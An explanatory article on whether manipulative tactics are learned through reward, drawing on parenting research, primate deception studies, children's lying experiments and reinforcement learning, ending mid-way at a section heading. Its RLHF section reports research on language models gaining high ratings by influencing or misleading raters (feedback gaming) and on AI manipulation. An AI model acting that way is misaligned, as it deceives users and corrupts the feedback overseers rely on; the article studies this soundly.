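# Can manipulative behaviour be learned through reward? Evidence from animals, children and AI agents

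## What reinforcement and manipulation mean

Reinforcement is learning in which a behaviour becomes more frequent because of its consequences. Psychologists first described it in animals and later in children, and computer scientists now use a version of it to train AI systems. Some of the behaviour it produces works by influencing other people, and an onlooker may call such behaviour manipulative.

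A child in a shop asks for a sweet, and the parent refuses. The child screams, and the parent buys the sweet. The next week, in the same shop, the child screams again. The obvious interpretation is that the child has learned that screaming brings sweets. The parent has probably learned something too, because buying the sweet stopped the noise. A Macmillan psychology textbook describes almost the same exchange, in which a father ends the screaming in the back seat by stopping the car for a snack.

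Two visits do not prove any of this, because the child may be tired and hungry at that hour every week and might have screamed even without last week's sweet. To say that reward produced the screaming is to say that the child would have screamed less if screaming had not been rewarded.

### How consequences change behaviour

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a string or pressed a platform. Food was visible outside. A cat new to the box clawed and bit at everything. Over repeated trials it stopped making the useless movements and escaped faster, for example in 6 or 7 seconds instead of 300. Thorndike summed up such results in the law of effect: actions that lead to a satisfying outcome in a situation become more likely when that situation returns.

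*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* traces both the later study of reward in animals and modern machine learning back to this law. It also describes Thorndike's less famous law of exercise, his proposal that people tend to repeat what they did before, regardless of the outcome. In the shop example, some of the second week's screaming could be plain repetition, and the sweet would then explain less of it.

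Reinforcement can be positive or negative. In positive reinforcement the behaviour adds something, as when the scream brings a sweet. In negative reinforcement the behaviour removes something unpleasant, as when the parent buys the sweet and the scream stops. The FPG Child Development Institute's *Negative Reinforcement*, a guide to teaching toddlers, explains that negative reinforcement makes a behaviour more common, while punishment, which many people confuse it with, is meant to make a behaviour rarer. Children's behaviour can also be negatively reinforced, as when a child who is told to tidy up shouts and the parent drops the demand.

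Both definitions depend on how the consequence affects the behaviour, not on whether it looks pleasant, so a scolding can be a reinforcer. *A Learning Theory Approach to Attachment Theory* describes children who feel unseen by their parents and find even angry attention rewarding. Such definitions risk being circular, since anyone can "explain" a frequent behaviour by saying that something must be reinforcing it. The explanation is informative only when someone has changed the suspected consequence and the behaviour has changed with it.

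The parent in the shop is also learning through reward. In the account just mentioned, the parent is rewarded for giving in with relief from distress and a return to warm exchange with the child. Psychologists call it a coercive cycle when a child's aversive behaviour and a parent's giving in repeatedly reinforce each other. *Increasing PRIDE Skills for Child Engagement Using CDI-Only iPCIT*, a study of training for parents of autistic children, describes the usual sequence. The parent tries to deal with the behaviour, the child escalates, and the parent backs off, which rewards the more intense behaviour. *Annual Research Review* describes theories in which such cycles form during the first five years of life and later spread to the child's interactions with teachers and other children.

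There is large-scale evidence that parents and children influence each other. Speyer, Hang and colleagues (2022), in *The role of harsh parenting practices in early‐ to middle‐childhood socioemotional development*, followed 14,037 British children at ages 3, 5 and 7. Their statistical model separated change within a family from lasting differences between families, and they found reciprocal relations between harsh parenting and children's difficulties. This fits the coercive cycle but is weaker evidence that reward drives it, because questionnaires filled in two years apart, mostly by mothers, cannot show that a parent rewarded a child's scream by giving in on a particular occasion.

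Reward can also build a behaviour that the learner did not have at the start. Trainers do this through a method they call shaping, in which they reward rough approximations first and then only closer ones. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues taught a pigeon to knock a ball with its beak by first rewarding it for looking at the ball. Parents can do the same by accident when they reward louder and louder behaviour. A parent might resist whining but give in to shouting, and some weeks later resist shouting but give in to screaming.

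Few parents give in every time, so the reinforcement their children get is usually intermittent, meaning that it follows the behaviour only some of the time. This affects how long the behaviour lasts once the rewards stop. According to a course text from Lumen Learning, children learn fastest when they are rewarded every time, but a child used to that may give up very quickly when no reward comes. A child whose screaming in the shop works one week in four will probably keep trying after three refusals in a row, because such runs are normal for that child.

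Extinction means both ending the reinforcement that maintained a behaviour and the decline in the behaviour that follows, sometimes after a temporary rise. *Feasibility pilot of an adapted parenting program* reports an example from the grandparent of an eight-year-old boy in Thailand. When the boy wanted a toy that the family could not afford, the grandparent walked away, and came back to find him calmer. Extinction would show as fewer demands on later visits, so calming down within one visit does not strictly qualify yet. Other caregivers in the programme reported such a decline, but they were relying on memory, and several other things had also changed at home.

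### Reinforcement learning in machines

In machine learning, reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. In each situation, the program takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Nobody tells the program which action is correct, so it has to try different actions and repeat those that lead to more reward.

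One widely used way to adjust a policy is the policy gradient. Suppose that a number θ (or, in a large system, billions of such numbers) determines the policy π. After taking action *a* in situation *s* and receiving reward *R*, the program changes θ as follows:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ ln π(a | s)

The last term, ∇ ln π(a | s), is the direction of change in θ that makes the action just taken more likely in that situation. The reward scales the step, so a larger reward changes θ more and a reward of zero leaves it unchanged. The learning rate α sets the overall step size. Because of the logarithm, the same reward changes θ more after a rare action than after a common one, which compensates for the rare action being taken, and so rewarded, less often.

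The shop makes a small worked example. A learner can either ask politely, which brings a sweet 20% of the time, or scream, which brings one 50% of the time. A sweet counts as a reward of 1 and a refusal as 0. One number θ sets the probability of screaming through the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The learner starts at p = 5%. Each visit ends in one of four ways:

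| What happens | Probability | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Screams, gets the sweet | p × 0.5 | +α(1 − p) |
| Screams, gets nothing | p × 0.5 | 0 |
| Asks, gets the sweet | (1 − p) × 0.2 | −αp |
| Asks, gets nothing | (1 − p) × 0.8 | 0 |

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding up gives the expected change per visit:

α × p(1 − p) × (0.5 − 0.2)

The bracket at the end is the contingency, or how much more likely the learner is to get the sweet by screaming than by asking. If asking worked as often as screaming, the bracket would be zero and the learner would not, on average, shift towards either behaviour. If asking worked better, screaming would fade. The factor p(1 − p) is small when either behaviour is rare, since a learner who rarely screams has few chances to find out that screaming works.

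With α = 1, the first visit raises θ by only 0.014 on average. To go from 5% to 95%, θ must rise from −2.94 to +2.94. Because the steps are so small, the number of visits is approximately the integral of 1 / (0.3 p(1 − p)) over that range, which is 49.67 / 0.3, or about 166. Screaming takes about 39 visits to climb from 5% to 10%, but only about 89 more to reach 90%.

These are averages, and individual learners would vary widely around them. One successful scream on the first visit would raise the probability of screaming from 5% to 12%, while one successful request would lower it only to 4.8%. The figure of 166 is also not an estimate for real children, because it depends on the learning rate. A rate of 0.1 would make it roughly ten times larger. The example does show that a learner can come to scream without representing the parent's mind. The update rule has no variable for the parent's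 embarrassment or beliefs, and a vending machine that rewarded the two actions at the same rates would train the learner in the same way.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and have it produce answers, which people rate or compare. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developers then train the language model to give answers with high predicted ratings. The situation is the conversation so far, the action is the answer, and the reward is the predicted rating. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that, without further constraints, a system trained this way likely has an incentive to win approval by any means available. The raters have usually been paid annotators, but *On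 Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes growing interest in learning from ordinary users' thumbs-up instead. This could lead to feedback gaming, where a model obtains good ratings by influencing or misleading the rater.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and whether the screaming child manipulates the parent depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups. Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses or damages the target's reasoning. Others see it as trickery that induces a false belief or an unfitting emotion, such as undeserved guilt. A third group sees it as pressure that falls short of coercion. Screaming for a sweet fits the pressure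 account well but the trickery account badly, since the parent knows what the child wants. Some philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, and others doubt that any definition will cover every case.

For AI systems, Carroll and colleagues divide the dispute into four aspects: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They say an incentive exists when a behaviour raises the reward that a system receives during training. The learner in the worked example has an incentive, and its size is the 0.3 in the formula. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because a system may have too little data or training to discover that the behaviour raises its reward. A system can also behave manipulatively without an incentive. An untrained system with random settings could do so by chance, but imitation is a far more likely route. Language models learn from novels and web pages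 full of people manipulating each other, and can reproduce that behaviour even if no rater has ever rewarded it.

Intent is harder to define. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They also discuss a stricter test by Hal Ashton, a co-author, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that the action will cause it, and benefits from it. The one-number learner meets three of these four conditions, since it could have asked politely, it registers the sweet, and the sweet is its reward. It does not meet the foresight condition because it makes no predictions.

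Another proposal they consider works less well for the same learner. It identifies agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If the two success rates were swapped, the learner would gradually return to polite requests, but only after it had experienced the new consequences, so such slow adaptation cannot show that a system planned anything.

Some philosophers therefore argue that manipulation does not require a plan to manipulate. Marcia Baron requires only that the influencer intends to reach some aim and is reckless about how they do so. Michael Klenk's indifference criterion, as *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) presents it, applies to influence that aims to be effective but is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. The criterion does not require malice and can describe automated systems, such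 as a chatbot whose training favours whatever persuades. But because it still refers to influence that "aims" to be effective, some of the difficulty about intent remains.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how someone or something is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. In their view, a person who notices the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The parent in the shop would then be coerced. But they also cite a definition of coercion as leaving the target a single acceptable choice, and a parent can usually walk out of the shop. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a related difficulty with the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone. Many people would call this manipulation, even though the nagging and its purpose are obvious. A child who fakes a stomach ache at the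 till, by contrast, is being covert, since the trick works only while the parent does not see through it.

Harm is hard to measure, although it looks like the easiest of the four. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues review, an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition requires a baseline for comparison. The parent is worse off than in a quiet shop, but people change all the time without being manipulated, and a news service that changes a reader's beliefs may have helped the reader. Deciding which changes are bad is a value judgement. Influence can also seem manipulative and yet help its target, as with some well-meant nudges, which steer people towards a choice without arguing for it.

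Recent work on AI has not settled on one combination of these aspects. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that the user cannot see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes it as influencing a target in pursuit of a goal without their full awareness or understanding. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), manipulation is influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens the target's capacity to reason, and deception is a special case. The word "deliberately" makes intent part of this definition, but covertness is not a separate condition.

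Here, manipulation means covert influence on another that serves the influencer's reward or goal. This definition requires covertness but not intent, which makes it useful for asking what reward can teach. The fake stomach ache qualifies, but the open scream does not. Both are learned tactics, a wider term for behaviour that persists because of its effect on other people, whether or not the actor understands or intends that effect.

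### Reward, foresight and blame

People who call a child or a chatbot manipulative often fail to separate three questions: whether reward produced the behaviour, whether the actor foresees its effect, and whether the actor is to blame.

Whether reward produced a behaviour depends on the actor's history, and the relevant evidence is how the behaviour changes when its consequences change. As the one-number learner shows, answering this question doesn't require a view about the actor's mind. Nor does the absence of a reward history show that the actor lacks understanding. A swindler who worked out a new trick by reasoning may understand it perfectly without ever having been rewarded for it.

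Showing that an animal or child foresees a reward takes separate evidence. *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age* describes a classic experiment in which researchers train an animal to press a lever for food, then let it eat until it is full. If the animal presses in order to get the food, it should now press less. After a great deal of training, it keeps pressing, which indicates a habit triggered by the lever itself. A behaviour can therefore begin as a way to get something and continue when the animal no longer wants it. Even an animal or child that does expect the reward may foresee only part of the effect. A child can know that screaming brings sweets without knowing that it works by embarrassing the parent in front of strangers. Successfully faking a stomach ache may take more understanding than that, or only a lucky first attempt that was rewarded.

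Blame depends on more than foresight. A three-year-old may know that screaming works and still be too young to be fully blamed for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates identifying manipulation from judging it, and most philosophers in its survey avoid definitions that make manipulation wrong by the meaning of the word. With AI systems, the blame may fall on somebody else. Carroll and colleagues insist that talk of a system's intent does not absolve its designers. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places where a lawyer might find intention, among them the designer's purposes, the purpose of the product and the user's own aims. It also suggests relying on the foreseeability of the harm, as in negligence law, which requires no intention. On that basis, a developer could be responsible for manipulation by a system that foresees nothing, provided that the developer could have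 foreseen it.

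## Showing that a deceptive tactic was learned: monkeys, apes and young children

A monkey near a stronger rival gives its species' alarm call for wild cats when no cat is there. The rival leaps away, and the caller takes the food. Like the fake stomach ache, the false call counts as manipulation, but it is less clear that the monkey learned it through reward.

The call has at least four possible explanations. It may be an inborn signal that the monkey gives when competition over food upsets it. It may be a habit that began when the monkey called by chance or in real alarm and got food as a result. The monkey may have copied another monkey. Or it may be carrying out a plan, calling because it expects its rival to believe a cat is near and run.

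A single call looks the same in all four cases. The differences appear over time and in new situations.

| Explanation | What an observer should see |
|---|---|
| Inborn signal | The behaviour appears without any relevant experience and continues even when it brings nothing |
| Habit learned by trial and error | The behaviour becomes more frequent after it succeeds, fades when it stops succeeding, and transfers poorly to new situations |
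| Copied tactic | The behaviour first appears in individuals who have watched others use it, before it has brought them any reward |
| Plan based on the other's belief | The behaviour fits what the other individual knows, even on the first attempt in a new situation |

These explanations can also combine. Monkeys are born with most of their calls, so a monkey that learned to give false alarms would be learning a new use for a call it already had. A child may work out a trick by reasoning and later repeat it out of habit.

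### The screaming baboon

In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten studied wild baboons in South Africa. They saw a juvenile approach an adult female who had just dug up food from hard ground. The juvenile looked around and then screamed, as young baboons do when an adult attacks them. His mother, who outranked the other female, chased her away. The juvenile then ate the food.

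In another case, a baboon fleeing an aggressive pursuer stopped and scanned the horizon, as baboons do when they have spotted a predator. The pursuer stopped to look too.

Byrne and Whiten called such behaviour tactical deception. *Competition-induced stress does not explain deceptive alarm calling in tufted capuchin monkeys* (Wheeler, Tiddi and Heistermann, 2014) quotes their definition, under which the act must belong to the animal's normal behaviour, the animal must use it where another individual is likely to misread it, and the animal must benefit from the misreading. The definition does not require the animal to intend the misreading.

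A history of reinforcement could explain the scream. Suppose the juvenile had once gone too close to a feeding adult, who threatened him. He screamed in real fear, his mother came, and the adult fled and left the food behind. After a few such accidents, he might scream whenever he saw an adult with food. Reward alone could also explain why he looked around. The scream would probably fail if his mother could see that nobody was attacking him, so he could learn to scream only when she was out of sight.

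Byrne later leaned towards learning as the explanation, writing with Zuberbühler in *Social cognition* (2006) that primates probably learn most deceptive tactics from experience and do not necessarily understand them as ways of changing another's mind. The animal usually innovates only by using a familiar action in a new context. But nobody reported seeing the earlier accidents from which the juvenile could have learned to use its scream this way, so the reinforcement account is also a guess.

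The psychologist Roger Thomas thought such stories had no place in behavioural science. In *Misdescription and misuse of anecdotes and mental state concepts*, he objects that an observer can never be sure of having seen everything relevant. The baboon that scanned the horizon may have noticed something the observer missed, or mistaken a rock for a predator. Thomas also suggests that the two baboons were playing follow-the-leader, which seems far-fetched, but his other suggestions are hard to rule out from one episode.

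Second, Thomas objects that observers build their conclusions into their descriptions. One report in Whiten and Byrne's collection described female baboons that "pretend" to want to groom a mother when they really want to touch her infant. Without the inference, he says, the observation is that a female grooms a mother and then touches the infant.

Cecilia Heyes, another psychologist, argued that apparent evidence of mind-reading in primates could always have a simpler explanation. The animal might have acted by chance, learned an association, or reasoned only about things it could see, such as which way another animal was facing. Collecting more anecdotes does not help if they all allow the same alternative explanations.

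The observers who reported these stories were not a neutral sample either. Whiten and Byrne (1988) remark that chimpanzees' reputation for deception comes partly from the people who study them, and ask whether the work attracts scientists keen to find cleverness. Researchers have since found that reports of deception are more common for species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which suggests that the reports are more than noise. But this finding does not favour planning over habit as the explanation for the animals' behaviour, because Zuberbühler and Byrne think that seemingly sophisticated social tactics may need little more than an efficient memory.

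### False alarms over bananas

Systematic evidence came from tufted capuchin monkeys in Iguazú National Park, Argentina. In *Monkeys crying wolf?*, Wheeler (2009) hung one to six wooden platforms from trees and put pieces of banana on them, using two to 30 bananas. A few high-ranking monkeys could monopolise the food when it was on one or two platforms, but not when it was spread over many. Observers followed one monkey at a time until the food was gone, and completed 499 follows.

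Capuchins give a call known as a hiccup when they see cats or snakes, and several hiccups in quick succession signal an urgent threat. To rule out the obvious honest reasons for such a burst, Wheeler counted it as a false alarm only if no predator or anything like one was in view, no other monkey had given an alarm in the previous minute, and the caller had not been attacked. The caller also had to show no sign of fear, such as fleeing or suddenly staring at the ground.

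Twenty-five bursts passed this test, and low-ranking monkeys gave 24 of them. Among the monkeys that Wheeler had followed at least 20 times, seven of the eight low-ranking ones gave a false alarm within their first 20 follows, and none of the four high-ranking ones did. The caller was within two metres of a platform with food in 20 of the 25 cases, although callers spent only about 43% of their time that close.

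The monkeys gave fewer false alarms when the food was spread over more platforms. Eight monkeys called more often when it was on one to three platforms than on four to six, two did the opposite, and one showed no difference. The total amount of food had no clear effect, although Wheeler had expected more false alarms when there was less food.

At least one neighbour fled in 10 of the 25 cases. In four of these, the caller climbed onto the platform and took banana pieces. In three, it was already there and carried on eating while others jumped off. In the other three, the caller could not get in because another monkey had stayed. The calls therefore probably brought the caller more food in seven of the 25 cases (28%), which would make the reinforcement intermittent.

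These findings show that false alarms can win the caller food, and that monkeys give them mostly when they are likely to do so. A history of reward would produce this pattern, since high-ranking monkeys can take the food anyway and gain little by calling. But Wheeler pointed out that stress could produce the same pattern without any learning. Low-ranking monkeys may be most stressed when others are keeping them from food concentrated in one place, and captive capuchins with high levels of the stress hormone cortisol give more of these calls.

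Wheeler and his colleagues tested whether stress caused the false alarms by measuring traces of stress hormones in the monkeys' faeces. The traces peak two to four hours after a stressful event, so the researchers could link a sample to a particular feeding experiment. If stress was the cause, hormone levels should have been higher around the platforms, especially in frequent callers. But levels averaged 627 nanograms per gram in periods with platforms and 1,173 in periods without them. Frequent callers showed much the same change as monkeys that never called. The researchers also had samples from nine monkeys on occasions with and without a false alarm. Six had higher levels when they called and three had lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

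Capuchins therefore do not need high levels of stress hormones to make the calls. Wheeler and colleagues think the most plausible explanation that involves some thinking is that the monkeys learned to link calling with food. They could not rule out another emotional mechanism, such as a form of anxiety that these hormones do not reflect. They think it very unlikely that capuchins intend to change what other monkeys believe.

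Nobody has shown that an individual capuchin gives more alarm calls after its calls have brought it food. A direct test of learning would reward some monkeys for alarm calls, leave others unrewarded, and later swap the groups. Researchers have trained macaques and gibbons to call for food, but the macaques already made that call around food, and the gibbons may have too. It is still uncertain whether a monkey can learn to use an alarm call to get food.

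Wheeler describes an earlier experiment in which great tits gave false alarms around food only when they were with birds they could not easily chase away. They also called more when the food was concentrated. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, found deceptive alarms in another primate, most often from adult females. These cases show that the tactic can be useful, but not how an individual came to use it.

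The listeners may be learning as well. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, 2012) reports that capuchins often ignore alarm calls when they are competing for food. False and honest alarms are acoustically indistinguishable, so the monkeys cannot be telling them apart by sound alone. False alarms can be fairly common and still work, because a monkey that ignores a real alarm may die, whereas fleeing from a false one only loses it some banana.

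### Chimpanzees and an uncooperative trainer

In the laboratory, researchers can control the reward. In 1979 Guy Woodruff and David Premack published an experiment with four young chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee knew where food was hidden but could not reach it, and a human trainer who did not know the location had to use the animal's behaviour to find it. A cooperative trainer shared the food, while a competitive trainer, who wore a mask, kept it. Over many trials the chimpanzees learned to withhold cues from the competitive trainer or to mislead him.

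This is much better evidence of learning than the baboon's scream, because the researchers recorded the behaviour before and after the chimpanzees experienced the consequences. The evidence that the chimpanzees planned to deceive the trainer is weaker. Critics noted how long the training took and suggested that the chimpanzees had merely learned to treat the mask as a signal that honest cues would go unrewarded. They could follow a rule such as "if the trainer wears a mask, don't point at the food" without thinking about the trainer's beliefs. A stricter test would introduce a new competitor without a mask, or one who had already seen where the food was, and count only the first trial.

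Three squirrel monkeys gradually learned a similar task. They reached towards the container with food for a cooperative trainer and towards the wrong container for a competitive one, who kept any food he found. The monkeys got a reward when the competitive trainer chose wrongly. They did not seem to consider whether a trainer knew where the food was, which would be expected if the behaviour was a habit.

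*Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (Call and Tomasello, 2008) reviewed 30 years of research and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but no evidence that they understand false beliefs. Later eye-tracking experiments reopened the question of false beliefs, because apes tended to look towards the place where a mistaken person would search. These findings do not prove that Woodruff and Premack's chimpanzees used an understanding of others, since they could have learned what to do through reward alone.

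### Crying in front of bystanders

Rhesus macaque infants scream when their mothers refuse to nurse them. The scream could be a learned tactic, but it is not deceptive, because the infant wants milk. Science News' *Public tantrums defeat monkey moms too* reports a study by Stuart Semple and his colleagues of free-roaming monkeys on Cayo Santiago, an island in Puerto Rico. For more than 300 bouts of crying, the researchers noted which other monkeys were within two metres and what the mother did.

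Mothers gave in 39% of the time with no other monkeys nearby, 53% with only relatives nearby, and 81% with unrelated, higher-ranking monkeys nearby. They had good reason to worry about bystanders, who were about 30 times more likely to attack the mother or infant during crying than at quiet times. (Live Science's *Crying Baby Monkeys Get on Everyone's Nerves* gives the figure as 35.) A mother who gives in ends both the noise and the danger, so her behaviour may be negatively reinforced, like that of a parent who gives in to a child.

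These figures show that crying succeeds more often in front of a threatening audience, but not whether infants have learned to take advantage of that audience, because they only record what mothers did once an infant was already crying. An infant that had learned this should cry sooner, longer or more often after a refusal when high-ranking strangers are near, and the difference should grow with experience. Even then, researchers would have to rule out that strangers simply frighten infants into crying.

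The figures also do not establish whether crying makes infants more likely to get milk, because they do not include how often infants get milk by staying quiet. Besides the risk from bystanders, crying infants risk aggression from their own mothers, who were about 400 times more likely to be aggressive towards them during crying than at other times.

The same gap appears in *Infants Receive More Care by Harassing Matings in a Multi-Level Primate Society*, a field study of monkeys in China. The researchers recorded 326 episodes of infants harassing mating adults, and the infants screamed in 107 of them. Receiving more care afterwards could reinforce the screaming, but showing that it did would require a record of how each infant's behaviour changed.

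### Children who discover deception in ten days

Researchers have watched children develop a deceptive tactic, starting before they first used it. Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues played a simple game with preschoolers in eastern China, whose mean age was 34.7 months, just under three years, according to *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (2018). Just over 80 children completed the experiment. Quartz's *Psychologists say kids with the skills to succeed in life are better* describes the procedure and results in more detail.

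The child hid a treat under one of two cups while the adult's eyes were closed. The adult then asked where it was. If the child indicated the correct cup, the adult kept the treat. If the child indicated the empty cup, the child won the treat. The adult explained these outcomes but did not suggest lying. Each child played ten rounds a day for ten weekdays.

The researchers sorted the children into three groups by how quickly they discovered the tactic. The percentages show how often the children misled the adult.

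| Group | Day 1 | Later days |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 35% | 100% from day 2 onwards |
| Intermediate | 0% | 67% on day 4, 100% by day 8 |
| Slow | 0% | 41% at the end |
| All children | 12% | 50% on day 2, 64% on day 4, 84% on day 10 |

A child who pointed at random would have misled the adult half the time, so the children's 12% on the first day shows a strong tendency to point to the truth. Most of them overcame it within two weeks. Experience with the game explains this change much better than maturation does, because the children were hardly older by then. An even stricter test would start rewarding honesty instead halfway through and check whether the children went back to it.

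The kind of learning is harder to identify. The average rose gradually, but this hides abrupt changes in many individual children. The fast group went from 35% to 100% overnight. A simple reward learner can also change this suddenly, so the jump doesn't necessarily show that the children had a sudden insight into the adult's mind.

The one-number learner from the shop example can also play this game, choosing between the two cups. Indicating the empty cup always wins and indicating the correct cup never does, so the contingency is 1, the maximum. If the learner starts with a 5% chance of indicating the empty cup and has a learning rate of 1, it needs about 50 rounds, or five days of this game, to reach 95%. With a learning rate of 5, its first win raises the probability from 5% to 86%. Fast learning can therefore produce a sudden change even if the learner has no idea what the adult believes.

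Even identical learners of this kind would split into roughly fast and slow groups by luck. Each has a 40% chance of choosing the empty cup at least once in the first ten rounds, and those that don't have to wait until a later day. But luck alone cannot explain the differences among the children, because the researchers could partly predict who would be fast.

Children who discovered deception sooner tended to score higher on tests of theory of mind and executive function. Theory of mind is the ability to understand that other people have their own desires, knowledge and beliefs. Executive function is a group of skills that includes planning, holding instructions in mind and stopping oneself from doing something. Gail Heyman, a co-author of the study, explains that children need theory of mind to realise that the adult does not know what they know, and self-control to avoid blurting out the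 truth.

The link with self-control is consistent with either a habit or a plan, because even a child who has learned only that pointing to the empty cup wins must resist the urge to point to the treat. The link with theory of mind is more suggestive of a plan, but children who do well on theory of mind tests may just learn games faster. An experiment could check this by replacing the adult with a machine that takes whatever is under the cup the child chooses. If children with better theory of mind learned faster against the adult but not against the machine, their understanding of minds would probably be the reason.

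### Teaching children about minds

Ding and another group of colleagues went beyond these correlations with a training experiment, reported in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015). They started with three-year-olds who had been unable to lie in a similar hiding game. They taught some children about mental states, including how a person can believe something false. For comparison, they taught others about physical concepts, such as quantities. The training took six sessions, one every other day, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*.

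Children who had learned about minds began to deceive consistently and were still doing so more than a month later. The comparison group was significantly less likely to deceive. Both groups could win treats by lying, so reward alone does not explain the difference. The training seems to have helped children discover or use a tactic that then won them treats. But lessons about false beliefs often involve somebody looking for an object in the wrong place, so the children may only have learned something specific about hiding games.

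Theory of mind and deception probably influence each other, because training children to deceive in a hiding game has also improved their theory of mind. Each time a child wins by misleading an adult, the child gets more evidence that the adult can be wrong. Practising a rewarded tactic could therefore teach the child why it works, so reward and understanding could both help explain the behaviour.

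Some components of theory of mind seem to matter more than others in the development of lying. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting at an average age of 46 months. Self-control predicted how the children's lying developed, as did understanding that people can want different things and that they know only what they have had access to. Understanding false beliefs did not predict it. This is some evidence against the idea that children lie because they plan to create a false belief. A child might need only the simpler thought that the adult has not seen where the treat is.

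Researchers disagree about how deliberate the earliest lies are. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* notes that parents report first lies at about two and a half, although most children under four fail tests that ask directly about false beliefs. Those tests require a child to follow a story and answer a question about it, so a child who fails may understand more than the result suggests.

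The best evidence that a lie is planned is that it changes with what the listener knows. A child who understands that an adult has already seen which cup is empty should not bother pointing to it to fool them. Mareike Klafka, in a dissertation at the University of Hamburg, found selective lying in three-year-olds but not in two-year-olds. By age four, children adapted their lies to what the recipient knew. Enough practice with informed and uninformed listeners could produce the same behaviour through habit, but habit could not explain it the first time a child met the situation.

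### Deception in infants and toddlers

Some deception seems to begin long before this. Hoicka, Prouten and Matthews (2026), in *The early deception survey (EDS)*, asked parents about 16 types of deception in children up to 47 months old. The youngest child reported to deceive was eight months old. From the parents' answers, the researchers estimated that a quarter of children use at least one of these types by 10 months, half by 16 months, three quarters by 24 months and nearly all (97.5%) by 38 months.

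Much of what the parents described was simple. Scientific Frontline's *Research shows some babies can grasp art of deception* (2026) describes two-year-olds who hid things, denied eating chocolate or claimed to need the toilet when it was time to tidy up. By three, some children exaggerated, invented stories ("a ghost ate the chocolate") or left out that they had hit their sibling first. A child can learn to eat chocolate out of sight because adults take it away when they see it, but making up a ghost seems to require some idea of what a parent might believe.

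The survey also provides a little evidence on copying and teaching. Children tended to understand deception better if their parents deceived them more, and children whose parents encouraged deception both understood and practised it more. However, most parents did not report encouraging it. The direction of influence is unclear, since a parent may start to play along with a child who is already good at tricks.

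The ages should be treated with caution because parents had to decide what counted as deception. Thomas's objection to descriptions that already contain the conclusion therefore applies here too. An infant who turns away with a forbidden object may be hiding it or just turning away. In one of the researchers' checks, with 85 children, the survey scores were unrelated to performance on deception tasks in the laboratory. Two parents of the same child generally agreed, but parents and nursery educators agreed poorly, although only ten such pairs took part.

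The parents may have been right even though the educators disagreed, because a child may deceive more at home if the trick works there but fails at nursery. A two-year-old who pretends not to hear "time to tidy up" may get a few more minutes of play from a parent, but none from an educator who walks over and starts tidying with the child. To test whether those extra minutes keep the child pretending, a study would have to change what happens after the child pretends.

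## Finding what rewards a child's difficult behaviour

A two-year-old who pretends not to hear "time to tidy up" may do it because it brings a few more minutes of play, because a parent comes over to coax, or for no reward. Behaviour analysts, who study how people's surroundings affect what they do, tell these possibilities apart with functional analysis, an experiment that varies the consequences of a behaviour to find which one maintains it. They usually use it for more serious behaviour, such as hitting, screaming and head-banging.

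Most of the children in this research have developmental disabilities, and many injure themselves, for example by banging their heads on a wall. Few people would call this manipulative, but the same method works for any learned tactic.

### Defining and recording the behaviour

*Functional Analysis Case Training*, a university textbook from Milne Publishing, lists defining the behaviour as the first step. "Has tantrums" is too vague, because two observers could disagree about when a tantrum starts. A usable definition might be "a scream loud enough to hear in the next room, counted as a new scream after three seconds of quiet".

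Two observers then record the same session independently and compare their records. Their agreement can be misleadingly high if the behaviour is rare. If both observers ignored the child and each marked a random 5% of ten-second intervals as containing a scream, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the intervals. Researchers therefore often use kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement.

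The next step is to read the child's records, interview people who know the child, and watch the child in everyday settings. The observer writes down what happened just before and after each scream. If screams usually follow an instruction, and the adult usually then drops it, a reasonable hypothesis is that the child screams to escape demands.

These notes can easily mislead, because a consequence that often follows a behaviour may not depend on it. A teacher might speak to a boy within ten seconds of 80% of his screams, which looks like a reward. But if she also speaks to him in 80% of comparable periods when he is quiet, screaming doesn't make her more likely to speak to him, so the contingency is zero. Even a real contingency may not matter to the child, since a scolding can follow every scream without affecting how often he screams. *Functional analysis* (2023), a review of the method's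 history, reports that such observations predict experimental results poorly, although they can help rule out unlikely rewards.

### The test conditions

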